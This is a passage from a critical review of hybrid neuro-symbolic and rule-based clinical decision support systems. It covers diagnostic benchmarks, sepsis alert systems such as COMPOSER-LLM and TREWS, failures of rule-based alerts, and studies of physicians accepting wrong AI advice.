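A much larger study also favoured explicit knowledge. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* compares seven language models with Exomiser on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. Exomiser is an established program that checks a patient's features, coded in a standard vocabulary, against those of known diseases. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.5% of cases, and the best language model did so in 23.6%. A gap that large across so many cases can't be due to chance. However, the researchers generated the prompts from the same coded features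 that Exomiser used, so the language models did not have the original narratives, which might have helped them.

Newer language models have been tested in other ways, but not in this comparison. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a study of 21 general-purpose models, published in April 2026. Researchers gave the models 29 standardized cases in stages during 2025 and found that they often did poorly at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's illness. Medical students scored the answers against a reference manual, so the results don't show whether the models have caught up with DXplain or Exomiser.

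### Hybrids tested on diagnosis and treatment

The Turkish gallbladder system has the most impressive score of any hybrid tested on clinical decisions. In *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts*, it answered 29 of 30 multiple-choice questions correctly (96.7%). Ten general surgeons averaged 82.3%, ten gastroenterologists 78.7%, and ten emergency physicians 71.0%.

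The comparison is circular, though, because the developers took the system's rules from the Tokyo Guidelines and the expert panel used the same guidelines to decide which answers were correct. One panel member had also checked the system's rules. The prompts for the two language models contained the main criteria as well, whereas the physicians had to answer from memory.

The test measures how closely each participant follows the Tokyo Guidelines, as the developers largely acknowledge. If the guidelines set a threshold too high, the system would still earn the point for applying it, while a physician who recognized the error and departed from the guidelines would lose one.

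Following guidelines does matter, since fourteen of the physicians' errors were moderate cases graded as mild, usually because the physician had overlooked the limit for symptom duration or white cells. But a physician with the guidelines open might avoid those errors without a hybrid. A better test would let physicians consult the guidelines, and would use real patients whose eventual diagnosis did not depend on the rules being tested.

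The study also has no results for the language models without the rules, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.2 chose the same answer on 27 of the 30 questions, and all 27 answers were correct, so each model alone must have scored at least 27, well above the surgeons' average. The arbiter was right on two of the other three questions, which brought the complete hybrid's score to 29. If the arbiter was choosing between the two models' answers, one of the models must have scored at least 28, and the hybrid beat its better language model by one question at most.

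The rules did catch some mistakes. They rejected one answer that graded a patient as mild despite a white cell count above 18,000, and another that recommended immediate surgery for an unstable patient with severe disease. But the models were already so accurate that a test of only 30 questions left little room to show an improvement.

The error the developers describe was a matter of judgement. A 58-year-old man had moderate cholecystitis, diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease, which put him at borderline risk for surgery. The system recommended operating early, but the panel preferred to drain the gallbladder first. The system's confidence was 0.72, compared with an average of 0.93 for its correct answers. Low scores might help physicians decide which cases to check more closely, but one error is far too little evidence to establish that.

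The published figures are also inconsistent. The breakdown by disease shows two wrong answers from the system, not one, and neither is in this patient's category. The physicians' errors total 172 in one sentence, but the counts for the three specialties add up to 204. These discrepancies would not change the ranking, but they make the exact percentages somewhat less reliable.

*Neurosymbolic Multi-Agent Artificial Intelligence versus General-Purpose Large Language Models* compared a second hybrid with two language models on 133 written cases of ileus, in which the bowel stops moving its contents along, and volvulus, in which the bowel twists. The hybrid diagnosed 75.2% correctly, GPT-4 Turbo 60.2%, and Gemini 2.0 Pro 58.6%. Invented information appeared in 1.5% of the hybrid's answers, 15.0% of GPT-4 Turbo's, and 9.8% of Gemini's.

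This is a substantial improvement, but better medical models could account for some or all of it. The hybrid used one specialized model to interpret images, another for clinical reasoning, and a third component to check the result, and it included neither of the models it was compared with. Testing the same system without the checking step would isolate that step's effect. The researchers also report that the hybrid made no critical safety errors in 133 cases, against rates of 3.8% for GPT-4 Turbo and 2.3% for Gemini. This is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

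The logical neural network for diabetes has a smaller lead over simpler methods. The best versions by Lu and colleagues were 80.5% accurate, compared with 77.0% for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Declaring every woman free of diabetes would have been about 65% accurate. The two most accurate networks still missed 40% and 47% of the women who had diabetes.

The test set contained only 154 women, so a difference of 3.6 percentage points is five or six of them and could easily be chance. The researchers may not have scored the two methods on the same women. An accuracy of 80.52% is 124 out of 154, but the random forest's 76.95% doesn't match any whole number out of 154. It does match 591 of the 768 women in the full data. The study included no conventional neural network or language model, so it can't show whether adding logic improved on a neural model alone.

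### Larger gains with stronger rules

*Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, gives the broadest evidence on hybrids that contain language models. It covers 21 studies with sample sizes from 20 to 197,761, and 14 of the studies reported a numerical comparison. The median improvement was larger when the rules had more control: 9% for structured output, 16% for rule-guided generation, 26% for knowledge retrieval, and 40% for iterative validation, where the symbolic layer can reject an answer.

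These percentages must be relative to the starting score, not percentage points of accuracy, because individual gains ran as high as 125.6%. A weak starting model makes a relative gain look larger. In the prostate study, for example, the same hybrid improved on GPT-4 by 59% for study inclusion, 5% for recurrence and less than 4% for PSA.

On a measure capped at 100%, a model that already scores above about 71% also cannot have a relative gain of 40%. The typical model in the iterative-validation studies therefore probably started out quite poor at its task. A hospital that starts with a model scoring 90% could see a relative gain of at most 11%.

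The pattern across the four designs is plausible, since a veto can stop an error that a prompt only discourages. But the 14 comparisons average only three or four per design, and they cover different tasks. The studies' high risk of bias came mainly from problems in the analysis, which the review found in 19 of the 21. Only nine studies tested their system on data from outside the setting where it was developed (external validation).

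Iterative validation is also slower and more expensive, and some of its advantage may come from giving the language model several attempts. A fair comparison would give the model alone the same time and budget, perhaps letting it check its answer or try again.

Newer neural models have probably narrowed the gap with hybrids, although no study has tracked the same hybrid across several generations of models. Most of the large improvements were measured against GPT-4 or models of a similar age. In the gallbladder study, which used much newer models, the rules could add almost nothing to the score. The questions in that study were tidy and closely tied to a well-known guideline, so rules might still add more on messy records or rare diseases.

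### When the rules themselves fail

A hybrid also has the faults of its symbolic layer, the simplest of which is missing or mistaken knowledge. DXplain missed a case of cryoglobulinemia, a disease of abnormal blood proteins, partly because its profile of the disease lacked one of the patient's laboratory findings. It ranked a torn aorta too low because it counted the duration of the patient's chest pain, three weeks, too heavily against that diagnosis. DXplain also can't suggest a disease that nobody has entered in its knowledge base, though all the correct diagnoses in that test were there.

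Rules also go out of date. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* reports that even the most advanced hospitals struggle to keep their rules current as medical knowledge changes. A test like the gallbladder one would not reveal this problem, because the same outdated guideline would supply both the rule and the answer it is checked against.

A rule can stop working even when its medical content is correct. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated several failures of rule-based alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. These alerts were not hybrids, but the symbolic layer of a hybrid can depend on the same codes and databases.

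One alert reminded clinicians to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009 the hospital's record system changed its internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but their alerts were not due for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones. One of the investigators discovered the fault in February 2013, when the alert failed during a demonstration. By then the system had missed an estimated 9,774 alerts.

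Another alert recommended lead tests for two-year-olds. Someone, apparently by accident, added conditions about sex and smoking status to the rule without specifying which values should count. The program treated the empty conditions as false, so the alert did not appear for 850 days. It should have appeared about 177,000 times in that period, though many of those would have been repeat alerts for the same child.

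Clinicians noticed much sooner when a fault produced too many alerts. After a server restarted, a drug database began returning no drugs for the group that includes aspirin. The system then advised clinicians to start such a drug in patients who were already taking one. Users complained almost immediately, but the repair took several weeks. A separate software upgrade led the system to recommend mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy.

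Such failures seem to be common. Of 29 chief medical information officers surveyed by Wright and colleagues, 27 had experienced at least one, though the respondents were volunteers from a mailing list and not a representative sample. By 2022, researchers had described 130 malfunctions of rule-based decision support in 28 articles. Only 29 of those descriptions included the potential effect on patients, so the amount of harm is largely unknown.

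*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* analyzed 68 cases from 14 US sites. The most frequent causes included mistakes in building or designing the rule and the arrival of new terms. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) gives nine examples of problems caused by lists of the ways to give a drug. For example, if a list meant for drugs that act on the whole body also includes eye drops, a rule may warn about a patient who is in no danger.

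Across the 68 cases, hospitals learned of malfunctions mainly from users' reports. A physician can report an absurd alert but has no reason to report one that never appears. The veto in a hybrid system could fail unnoticed in the same way. If a hospital changed its code for penicillin and nobody updated the allergy rule, a language model's recommendation of penicillin would pass the check. The gallbladder system's sample output includes the line "Constraint Violations: None", which a physician would see whether the rule had approved the drug or failed to recognize it.

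## How are hybrids used in care, and what do clinicians do with their output?

Few strict hybrids have reached patients. In most warning systems that hospitals use today, a program trained on past records produces a risk score, and fixed rules determine when the score triggers an alert and who receives it. Those rules mostly concern timing and workflow, so these systems are hybrids only in a loose sense. Sepsis warning systems are the best-studied example, and researchers have turned one of them into a strict hybrid by adding medical knowledge.

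### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early antibiotics improve survival, but the early signs also occur in many other illnesses, so hospitals run programs that scan patients' records and warn staff about likely cases.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model missed two thirds of cases in an outside test. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, so it partly detected what clinicians already suspected, and a warning that depends on their suspicion is of little use for prompting it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

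Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built from decision trees that each hospital can tune on its own records. Like the first version, it isn't a neural model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop in the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert at two of the health systems but not at the other two. The study did not measure whether patients did better. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were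 using the new version.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, combines a learned score with a medical rule that withholds an alert until the record shows a sign of organ dysfunction. Physicians get somewhat less warning but have something to verify at the bedside. TREWS is close to a hybrid, although its developers describe the learned part only as machine learning, not as a neural network.

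A physician who receives an alert can open a page that lists the measurements behind it, with the most influential ones starred. The physician then confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports on two years of use at five hospitals, during which TREWS generated 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, or about a third of all alerts. The times include any wait before someone opened the page, so they don't show how long the decision took.

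Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at one hospital and found that they were willing to use TREWS without understanding its reasoning, contrary to what MYCIN's designers had assumed. Most could not explain how TREWS differed from the rule-based alert it had replaced, and some wrongly thought that it compared measurements with fixed thresholds. They trusted it because of their own experience with it, recommendations from colleagues, and published studies. They had little time to explore the on-screen explanations and put more weight on examining the patient. That is a fairly good check, since the program has no data on how the patient looks.

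*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports the best-known result for TREWS. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared prompt confirmation with late or no confirmation, not care with and without TREWS. Clinicians may respond faster when a case is clear or the ward is quiet, and either could affect survival. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine studies of AI systems in live use and rated this one at serious risk of bias.

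Cleveland Clinic (2025), which has invested in the company behind the system, Bayesian Health, has been less careful in its publicity. It announced that the model's performance and high adoption "led to an 18% relative reduction in mortality". Healthcare Dive describes the comparison correctly and lists MemorialCare and the University of Rochester among the other users. The US regulator, the FDA, cleared the company's sepsis device on 30 April 2026 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026).

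COMPOSER is a neural network developed at the University of California San Diego. Every hour, it uses the vital signs, laboratory results and other data of patients in two emergency departments to estimate their risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours. If a patient's data are too unlike its training data, it returns "indeterminate". Fixed rules suppress the alert for patients who are receiving only comfort care or have already begun sepsis treatment, and silence it for 8 or 12 hours after a response. COMPOSER is not a strict hybrid, because these rules determine who needs an alert without defining what counts as evidence of sepsis.

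Nurses see COMPOSER's alerts first because they open patients' charts more often than physicians do. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that nurses chose to notify a physician immediately for about 55% of alerts and left only 5.9% unanswered. Earlier work had found that about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct. If that was still true, most of the alerts that nurses passed on were false. Passing them on may still be sensible, because a physician's second look is a small burden compared with a missed case of sepsis. But the nurses' check filtered out less than half of the alerts, and the physician still had to make the diagnosis.

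In the five months after COMPOSER's launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4% would have died without it, a reduction of 1.9 percentage points. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical model's prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. Some rise was plausible, since the five months ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes are worse in winter. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. The study did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

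### COMPOSER as a strict hybrid

The San Diego group then added a language model and explicit medical knowledge to COMPOSER, creating COMPOSER-LLM. The system still sends an alert immediately if the neural network's score is above 0.75, and sends none if it is below 0.5. Between those values, the language model searches the patient's notes for signs such as fever, low blood pressure or a history of fluid loss. It checks for each sign three times, and the system takes the majority answer.

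A calculator then compares severe sepsis with 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure, pancreatitis and a blood clot in the lung. For a disease D and the signs s₁ to sₘ that the language model found, it computes

P(D | signs) = P(D) × P(s₁ | D) × … × P(sₘ | D) / P(signs)

Two physicians helped choose the signs, and the developers tuned the probabilities on past patients. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the signs are independent once the disease is known, but they often aren't. A patient in shock is likely to have both low blood pressure and low urine output, so the calculator may count much the same evidence twice. Finally, a fixed rule triggers an alert if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the language model also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

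Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, ran the system on live records from 754 emergency encounters in 2024. They compared it with COMPOSER alone and with a simpler version whose calculator considered only sepsis.

| | COMPOSER alone | Calculator for sepsis only | Calculator for all 19 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
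| Share of sepsis cases caught | 70.8% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 25.1% | 36.3% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per 100 patient-hours | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.86 |

The researchers also tried asking the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis. On past records, that version caught 34.4% of cases, and 35.1% of its alerts were correct. The full hybrid caught 72.1% of cases, and 52.9% of its alerts were correct. This is one of the few direct tests of the same neural models with and without explicit knowledge, and the knowledge clearly helped. The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, is weak by current standards, so a newer one might gain less from it.

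The scoring favors the hybrid, though. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a patient without it counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked third for a patient without it, the system could therefore raise a false alarm that was not counted. The study also included only patients whose COMPOSER score had exceeded 0.5 at some point, so it did not count as missed any case of sepsis that never exceeded that score.

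The hospitals ran the system silently, so no clinician saw these alerts. The clearest hybrid among the sepsis systems therefore has no acceptance rate and no evidence about patient outcomes.

*How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (Tripathi, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes another strict hybrid, which audits past sepsis treatment. A language model helps sort the drug names in old records into categories, and eight expert rules score how closely the care followed guidelines. Antibiotics given within 60 minutes score 1, and antibiotics given at 90 minutes score 0.61. Only 13% of 2,438 past episodes met the one-hour limit. But many patients had apparently received antibiotics before the recorded onset of sepsis, and the rule penalized this early treatment. As with the outdated creatinine in the gallbladder example, a reasonable rule gave a misleading result because of a problem with its input.

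### Randomized trials of sepsis alerts

Randomized trials give better evidence about patient outcomes, but they have tested simpler systems than COMPOSER-LLM. One trial used the Epic model in a single emergency department and sent its alerts to a pharmacist as well as the treating team. Taj and colleagues report that, among 598 patients with sepsis, those in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The alert group also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. A mediocre model can apparently help if its alerts reach someone who has time to act on them.

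Other results are mixed. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert and about 60% did without it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes another trial that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

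*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of alerts in emergency departments and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. It's hard to know how much of such a difference the software caused, because hospitals often train staff and reorganize sepsis care when they introduce an alert.

### Computer-read electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. For decades, ECG machines have printed a provisional interpretation with the tracing, and a physician confirms or corrects that interpretation. Conventional programs measure the waves and apply written criteria, so they are rule-based rather than hybrid. Physicians can check the interpretation relatively easily because it is on the same page as the tracing.

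Even so, physicians miss some errors. Bogun and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, examined 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients (24%), the ordering physician did not correct the mistake, and 39 patients received inappropriate drug treatment as a result. ECG programs have changed since then, so the computer's error rate may be out of date, but the study is still useful because it observed what physicians did with wrong interpretations in ordinary care.

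Newer neural models look for conditions that a physician can't reliably see on the tracing. Taj and colleagues describe a trial of one such model with 22,641 patients at 45 primary care sites. The model flagged patients likely to have a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Clinicians who received the model's results newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care. Among patients the model flagged, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%.

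To check this model's result, the physician has to order an ultrasound scan of the heart, because rereading the ECG would not settle whether the model is right. The scan takes longer but provides independent evidence. About four in five flagged patients did not receive the diagnosis, either because the flag was wrong or because nobody did the scan. This system is also not a hybrid, since a neural network does all the diagnostic work.

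### Insulin doses that a clinician approves

People with type 1 diabetes who use an insulin pump need its settings adjusted from time to time. DreaMed Advisor analyses a patient's glucose readings and insulin records and proposes new settings. A clinician reviews the proposal before it reaches the patient, unlike in automatic insulin delivery. The software imitates how specialists adjust doses. It is closer to an expert system that adapts to each patient than to a neural model, so it is not a strict hybrid.

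*Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri et al., 2020) reports a randomized trial comparing the software with specialist physicians. The 108 participants were aged 10 to 21 and used insulin pumps. For six months they received new settings every three weeks, based on either the software's advice or a physician's judgement. Glucose stayed in the target range 50.2% of the time with the software and 51.6% with physicians, a difference small enough to meet the trial's test for the software being no worse. Three severe diabetes-related events occurred in the physician group and none in the software group, too few to show that either approach was safer.

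The trial supports using the software to save specialists' time. It does not show how much the clinician's approval contributed, because no group of patients received the software's advice without it. The three weeks between adjustments leave ample time for review, and the next glucose readings can reveal a poor decision.

### Language models that prepare or check a case

Language models can also interview the patient and leave the decisions to a physician. Google researchers tested this with AMIE, a conversational system for medical diagnosis. In the guardrailed version, AMIE takes the patient's history but must not give individual medical advice. It then drafts a case summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a treatment plan, which a physician edits and approves before the patient receives anything. The guardrail restricts what AMIE may tell the patient but does not encode how to diagnose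 a disease, so this version is a constrained language model and not a strict hybrid.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi et al., 2025) tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE produced better histories, summaries and plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians working under the same restrictions. Overseeing AMIE also took physicians less time than a full consultation did in earlier work. The human clinicians were at a disadvantage because they had to follow an unfamiliar procedure designed for the machine. No real patients took part, so the study can't show whether the physician's sign-off prevents harm.

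At Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, clinicians saw patients and made the decisions while a tool called AI Consult checked their notes in the background. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o and showed green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician could consider, and red for a possible safety problem that the clinician had to look at. AI Consult was only loosely a hybrid, because the colours and the points at which it ran were fixed but the medical judgement came from the language model.

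*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Clinicians also left red warnings unresolved less often after Penda began coaching them and encouraging them to use the tool. How patients said they felt afterwards did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Better records may explain part of the fall in errors, because the reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down.

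Taj and colleagues found only one eligible trial of language models. In it, 50 physicians worked through standardized cases, and access to the model did not improve their diagnostic reasoning. Unlike the physicians in that trial, clinicians using AI Consult did not have to decide when to ask it for help.

### Alert fatigue and overrides

Clinicians who receive many unhelpful alerts tend to develop alert fatigue and stop paying attention to them. Henry and colleagues report that users of most decision support systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts. Staff at one large health system acknowledged just 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to Mirugwe. In contrast, staff responded to 89% of alerts from TREWS and 94% from COMPOSER. COMPOSER's nurses each received fewer than two alerts a month, and both teams spent months working with staff on the design. These percentages are only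 roughly comparable, since responding to COMPOSER meant clicking one of three options, while responding to TREWS meant evaluating the patient.

A high override rate does not prove that clinicians check alerts carefully. In the first outside test of the Epic model, a clinician who dismissed every alert without reading it would have been right 88% of the time, but would also have rejected every correct warning.

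Clinicians can override two kinds of drug alert at similar rates but be right far more often about one than the other. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, studied rule-based warnings that appeared when clinicians prescribed. Clinicians overrode 77% of the allergy warnings and 78% of the recommendations about patients with poor kidney function. In samples they reviewed, the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

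Acceptance rates are also hard to interpret, especially for sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts a clinician to do both is therefore more likely to be counted as correct. Untreated sepsis doesn't count as a case, so neither the system nor the clinician is scored as having missed it. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting wrong advice in cases whose correct diagnosis they know and counting how often physicians follow it.

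## How often does the physician's check fail?

When researchers plant wrong advice in an experiment, physicians often accept it. The failure rate has ranged from about one case in seven to nine in ten, depending on the task, the physicians' experience, and what the researchers counted as a failure. Physicians in these experiments also rejected a good deal of correct advice. If a machine is usually right, these rejections can cause more wrong diagnoses than the check prevents.

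None of the experiments tested a hybrid system. Some used a real neural model, such as a language model. In others, the researchers made up the suggestions and presented them as the output of an AI system. Making up the suggestions lets researchers control which ones are wrong. It also lets them set the error rate, which they usually set high so that there are enough errors to study.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

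In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

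When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time, the moderately experienced 81.3%, and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience made much more difference when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. In ordinary care, that mistake can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

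It is hard to tell how many of the wrong ratings the suggestions caused, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. Some of the 12 may have been difficult cases that the radiologists would have misjudged anyway. Some of the wrong ratings might also have made no difference to a patient, since BI-RADS categories 1 and 2, for example, both count as benign.

Two smaller studies did include unaided readings. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with and without AI assistance. Automation bias occurred in 36.1% of the cases where the researchers had planted a discordant AI suggestion.

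The other study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans twice, once with marks from detection software and once without. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and some of the marks pointed to harmless features that resembled one. Inexperienced readers rated those scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only about three readers in each group, one unusually cautious person could change the result. The scale also allowed for degrees of suspicion, so readers who stopped calling a scan unremarkable had not necessarily diagnosed an aneurysm.

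### Correct diagnoses that wrong advice overturned

A more direct way to measure the harm is to record each physician's diagnosis before and after the advice. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, did this with 181 primary care physicians and 78 medical students in Sweden. The participants looked at 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each and classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected, or having fluid behind it without an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that one of the researchers had invented. These probabilities favoured the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for the other three.

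On those three photographs, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. Participants initially gave 322 correct answers and abandoned 174 of them (54%) after seeing the wrong advice. Probably only a small part of that 54% came from people changing their minds regardless of the advice, because participants abandoned only 9% of their correct answers when the advice agreed with them, according to the published counts.

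Hedman and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians. The conclusion seems to rest on an automation bias score, the number of correct answers that participants abandoned divided by the number they kept. The most experienced group scored 0.9, just under the cutoff of 1, but that score means that wrong advice overturned about 47% of their correct answers. Their accuracy on the three photographs fell from 56% to 36%, so although they started out more accurate than less experienced participants, their experience did not protect them much.

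The failure rate also depends on what researchers count. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images, counted any answer that matched the machine's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have reached it alone. In the eardrum study, participants gave a wrong final answer in 75% of the cases with wrong advice. The lower figure of 54% covers only the cases they had first diagnosed correctly. The 75% figure better indicates how many errors get past a physician, and the 54% figure how many the machine caused.

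### Mistakes by real software

Planted errors might be more or less obvious than the errors a real program makes. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, avoided this problem by using a neural network's own errors. The network had performed well on laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of 21 hospital X-ray examinations of arms and hands. Twelve of the 21 showed nothing wrong, so a program that called every examination normal would have been right just as often.

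The 94 participants were radiographers, who take X-rays, and radiography students. Each judged three examinations, first alone, then with a heat map of the areas the network had relied on, and finally with the network's diagnosis and reported confidence. The feedback improved accuracy except when the network was wrong or when students were judging abnormal examinations. Participants' trust in the network fell during the study, so they apparently noticed a problem, but not reliably enough to ignore the network when it was wrong.

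Researchers have been concerned for much longer about errors by rule-based programs that read electrocardiograms (ECGs). *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) extended this research from diagnosis to treatment. In its trial, 105 hospital trainees heard a short case, interpreted an ECG and chose how to manage the patient.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined the ECGs of 988 Swedish primary care patients in whom software had reported one of these two irregular heart rhythms. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Physicians left 36 of these errors (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood-thinning drugs inappropriately as a result.

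The physicians could see the tracing, and the software was right 91% of the time, so the situation was much more ordinary than in an experiment with dozens of planted errors. The failure rate was still higher than the 24% that Bogun and colleagues found in their older study of atrial fibrillation. Both studies relied on physicians' records, and neither shows how many of these ECGs the physicians would have misread without the software.

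### Language models and written cases

Language models can advise on a whole case, including possible diagnoses and which tests to order. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of such advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half received the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

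Physicians with the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the altered ones. The gap was slightly larger for their leading diagnosis, at 90.5% against 76.1%. MedPath's copy of the trial registration shows that a reasonable alternative diagnosis earned half marks, so these percentages are not simply the share of cases that physicians got right.

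The averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because even the second group received correct advice on three of its six cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the wrong suggestions lowered reasoning scores by about 23 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the effect on physicians who read a wrong suggestion was probably larger.

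However, every physician in the trial had access to GPT-4o, so part of the gap may come from the second group losing the benefit of good advice rather than from the harm of bad advice. Sánchez also points out that the trial had no untrained group. The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, ran a similar test on 59 nurses and 9 physicians, whom they recruited through an online panel without independently checking their credentials. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation generated by a language model, and accepted or rejected the model's output. The output was intentionally wrong in 11 of the cases.

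The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true acceptance rate for wrong recommendations could be as high as 54%. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost points accordingly, so they had good reason to become suspicious of a system that was wrong about half the time. On average, they reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, but they often accepted them anyway.

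### When the machine misses a finding

In all these studies, the machine gave a wrong answer that people could accept or reject. A program that looks for cancers can also fail to mark one, and a reader who then overlooks it makes an omission error.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, studied ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed the same mammograms with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the test used 60 mammograms. The AI missed a cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

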